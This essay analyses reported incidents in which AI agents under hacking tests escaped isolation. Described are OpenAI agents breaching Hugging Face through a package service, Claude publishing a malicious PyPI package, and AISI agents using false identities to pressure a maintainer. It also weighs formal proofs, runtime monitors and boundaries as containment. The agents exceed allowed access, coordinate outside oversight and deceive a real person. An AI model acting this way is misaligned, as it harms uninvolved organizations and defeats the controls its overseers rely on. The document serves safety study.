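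According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

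The agents also took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base for the attack. The application had accepted requests from anyone on the internet. Modal confirmed that its platform's isolation held, meaning the agents did not get from this customer's part of the platform into any other customer's. A proof that Modal keeps its customers apart would have been correct, and its assumptions might all have been true, but this customer would still have lost control of the application. Separately, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

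Investigators disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

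Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate formal safety proofs, argue that if AI can carry out dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to model it too. The OpenAI incident casts doubt on this argument, because the agents seriously damaged a company unrelated to their tasks even though they had a false model of the program they were mainly trying to influence.

### Warnings before the attack

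OpenAI had several chances to notice that its isolation had failed. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 4 the agents' heavy use of the package service crashed it, and engineers found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They repaired the flaw they knew about and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

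These warnings support the advocates' case for runtime monitors with automatic fallbacks. If a proof had assumed that the agents were offline, the first unauthorized connection in May would have violated that assumption, and a fallback could have ended the run without waiting for anyone to judge how serious the connection was. OpenAI now has a monitor that examines agents' written reasoning. The company says this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, but the monitor would only have had to detect that agents were breaking the rules of their own environment, which requires no information about Hugging Face.

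Hugging Face, the victim, learned much less from its own records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents but says that the company didn't know which model they used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence on July 20 that the agents were its own.

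### A connection that nobody knew about

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Each time, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

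A safety theorem for such a test could have the form

C → H

where C means "the test machines have no internet connection" and H means "no real system outside the test comes to harm". In logic, a statement of this form is true whenever C is false, whatever happens to H. A verifier could therefore have accepted a flawless proof of it while Claude was breaking into real companies. Checking C doesn't require a proof, since somebody could have tried to open a public website from one of the machines. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every internet path before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem.

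In one incident, Claude had to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, a model that couldn't reach its practice target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

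The remaining incident harmed a company that neither the testers nor the model had in mind. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, expecting a fictional company's computers to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package collected the company's login details, and Claude used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic says Claude hadn't known the company existed.

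Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the registry were real, and called that "NOT okay". It then concluded that the registry was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. When scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. A runtime monitor could have done better only if its own model of the environment had included a firmer prediction, such as that only a short list of practice machines would install the package. The first unexpected download would then have shown that the monitor's model was wrong.

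PyPI's security systems removed the package, but the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected the intrusions. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them on July 24, at least twelve weeks later. Such delays can distort estimates, based on experience, of how often a model of the world is wrong. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An estimate made from the same records in June would have been zero, because nobody had looked for incidents. Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to the next test, since four of the six runs used the same exercise and so shared the same mistake.

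### Permission to use the whole internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorized actions by agents against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The agents never left their sandboxes. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

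Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are hard to interpret because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Even if engineers had proved that the sandboxes were completely isolated from one another inside AISI's computers, the agents could still have interacted through outside systems like GitHub.

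In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent deceiving a real person over a sustained period without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. It also warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

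AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet to fetch tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible without exceeding its limits, but others misbehaved even when their instructions were correct.

### The assumptions a proof would have needed

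The investigators did not test any of the formal methods on these incidents, so the table below is an analysis based on their accounts. The last three columns give judgments on whether each method would have registered the damage. The other two Anthropic incidents depended on the same assumption as the one involving the package.

| Incident | Assumption a proof would have needed | Did it hold? | World model | Impact measure | Verified boundary |
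|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The package service gives no other access to the internet | No | Only if it included that route | Partly, as a gain in the agents' own abilities | Yes, if the proof covered the service |
| OpenAI's agents work together | Agents can't affect one another through the service | No | Only if it included what the service stores and shows | Hardly, because most single messages change little | Yes, if the proof covered the service |
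| A Modal customer loses control of an application | Modal keeps its customers apart | Yes | Only if it included the application's weakness | Partly, as for Hugging Face | Not at Modal's boundary, because the application was open to the internet |
| Claude's package runs on 15 systems | The test machines are offline | No | Yes, if it treated the registry as real and allowed for anybody installing the package | Not if it treated the registry as simulated | Yes, if the boundary covered every connection |
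| AISI's agents target a maintainer | Agents use the internet only to fetch tools | No | Only if it included the maintainer and allowed for deception | Little, because the attempts failed | No, because AISI had permitted the access |

A verified boundary does best in OpenAI's case. Engineers could have required that the package service send no outside request except for an approved package, and that nothing one agent does affect what the service shows another. Neither property mentions Hugging Face, but a proof of both, for a system in which the service was the only way out, would have protected it along with every other company the agents might have chosen. (Strictly, a boundary registers only that something has crossed it, not what damage follows.)

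Such a proof would have been a big job. The service was another company's commercial product, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws in it. If engineers had verified only the sandbox, they would have had to assume that the service behaved well, and the agents would still have escaped because that assumption was false. OpenAI also found that a proof or check at one moment isn't enough. It warns in its report that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap, and it recommends using AI agents to keep attacking the system's security invariants to see whether they still hold. An invariant proved for the old configuration may not hold in a new one, so it has to be proved again after a change.

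A world model could easily have included Hugging Face, since OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. But the model would have lacked the route by which the harm reached Hugging Face.

The security company that installed Claude's package is a different kind of omission, which a cautious formal model could have handled. Even without knowing that such companies exist, engineers could have assumed that anybody might install anything on a public registry and required the agent to publish nothing that would harm whoever ran it. The same caution left the reservoir with no safe release, but Claude's test didn't require it to publish anything on a real registry, so a ban on publishing there wouldn't have interfered with the test. An agent whose job is to publish software couldn't do that job under a ban, so a verifier would have to establish that each package is harmless to everyone who might run it.

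Critch's boundary measure would have shown no infiltration at the security company, because the malicious package came in through the scanner, which exists to take in packages.

An impact measure called attainable utility preservation could have penalized OpenAI's agents for getting onto the internet or becoming administrators, even if its model of the environment did not include Hugging Face, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability, which counts only losses, would have missed these gains. But gaining access was the task in these hacking tests, so a penalty large enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face might also have stopped the agents from attempting their assigned exercises. The penalty would also have assessed each agent separately, and the average agent on the message board sent only about 60 messages and files.

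In AISI's case, the simplest fix would have been a tighter boundary. The institute already used detailed network controls in all its other tests and is now adding them to its simulated networks. An agent whose network access is limited to downloading tools from approved sites couldn't contact a maintainer. This fix wouldn't work for agents whose job includes writing to people, because no boundary policy can check whether a message is honest.

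### Hostile steps and ordinary ones

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a failure in how the tests were set up and run than to a failure of alignment, that is, of what the models were trying to do. It contrasts them with OpenAI's incidents, in which agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open and had been told that everything was simulated. Anthropic has an interest in this reading, but the company does not excuse the models entirely. It says that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish the package fell short of ideal behavior, and that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognizing that the target was real.

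Whether an agent is misinformed or malicious matters a great deal to people who train AI models, but less for containment. If the premise "the machines are offline" is false, outsiders are unprotected against either kind of agent.

The incidents are weaker evidence for the worry that harmless steps add up to a harmful whole, because many of the steps were plainly hostile. Agents used other people's login details, took control of servers, published malware and invented identities. A verifier with a rule against any of these actions could have rejected that step without examining the rest of the trace. In some of their recorded reasoning, the agents also acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized.

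Several decisive steps in the incidents were ordinary uses of permitted services. An agent requested a package and left a note where the next agent could read it. A security scanner installed a new package, as it did every day. An agent posted a public message asking for help with a task. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions into paths that aren't apparent when people assess each weakness separately. In OpenAI's own incident, agents used permissions it had given them to build the first version of a message board, which made the later attack much more effective.

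These incidents don't show how often AI agents harm outsiders in everyday use, because all three testers asked agents to hack and removed safeguards that the public versions have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task more than 100-fold. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Everyday coding agents also install packages, publish code and write to strangers on GitHub, and their developers know no more than OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI did about who might be affected.
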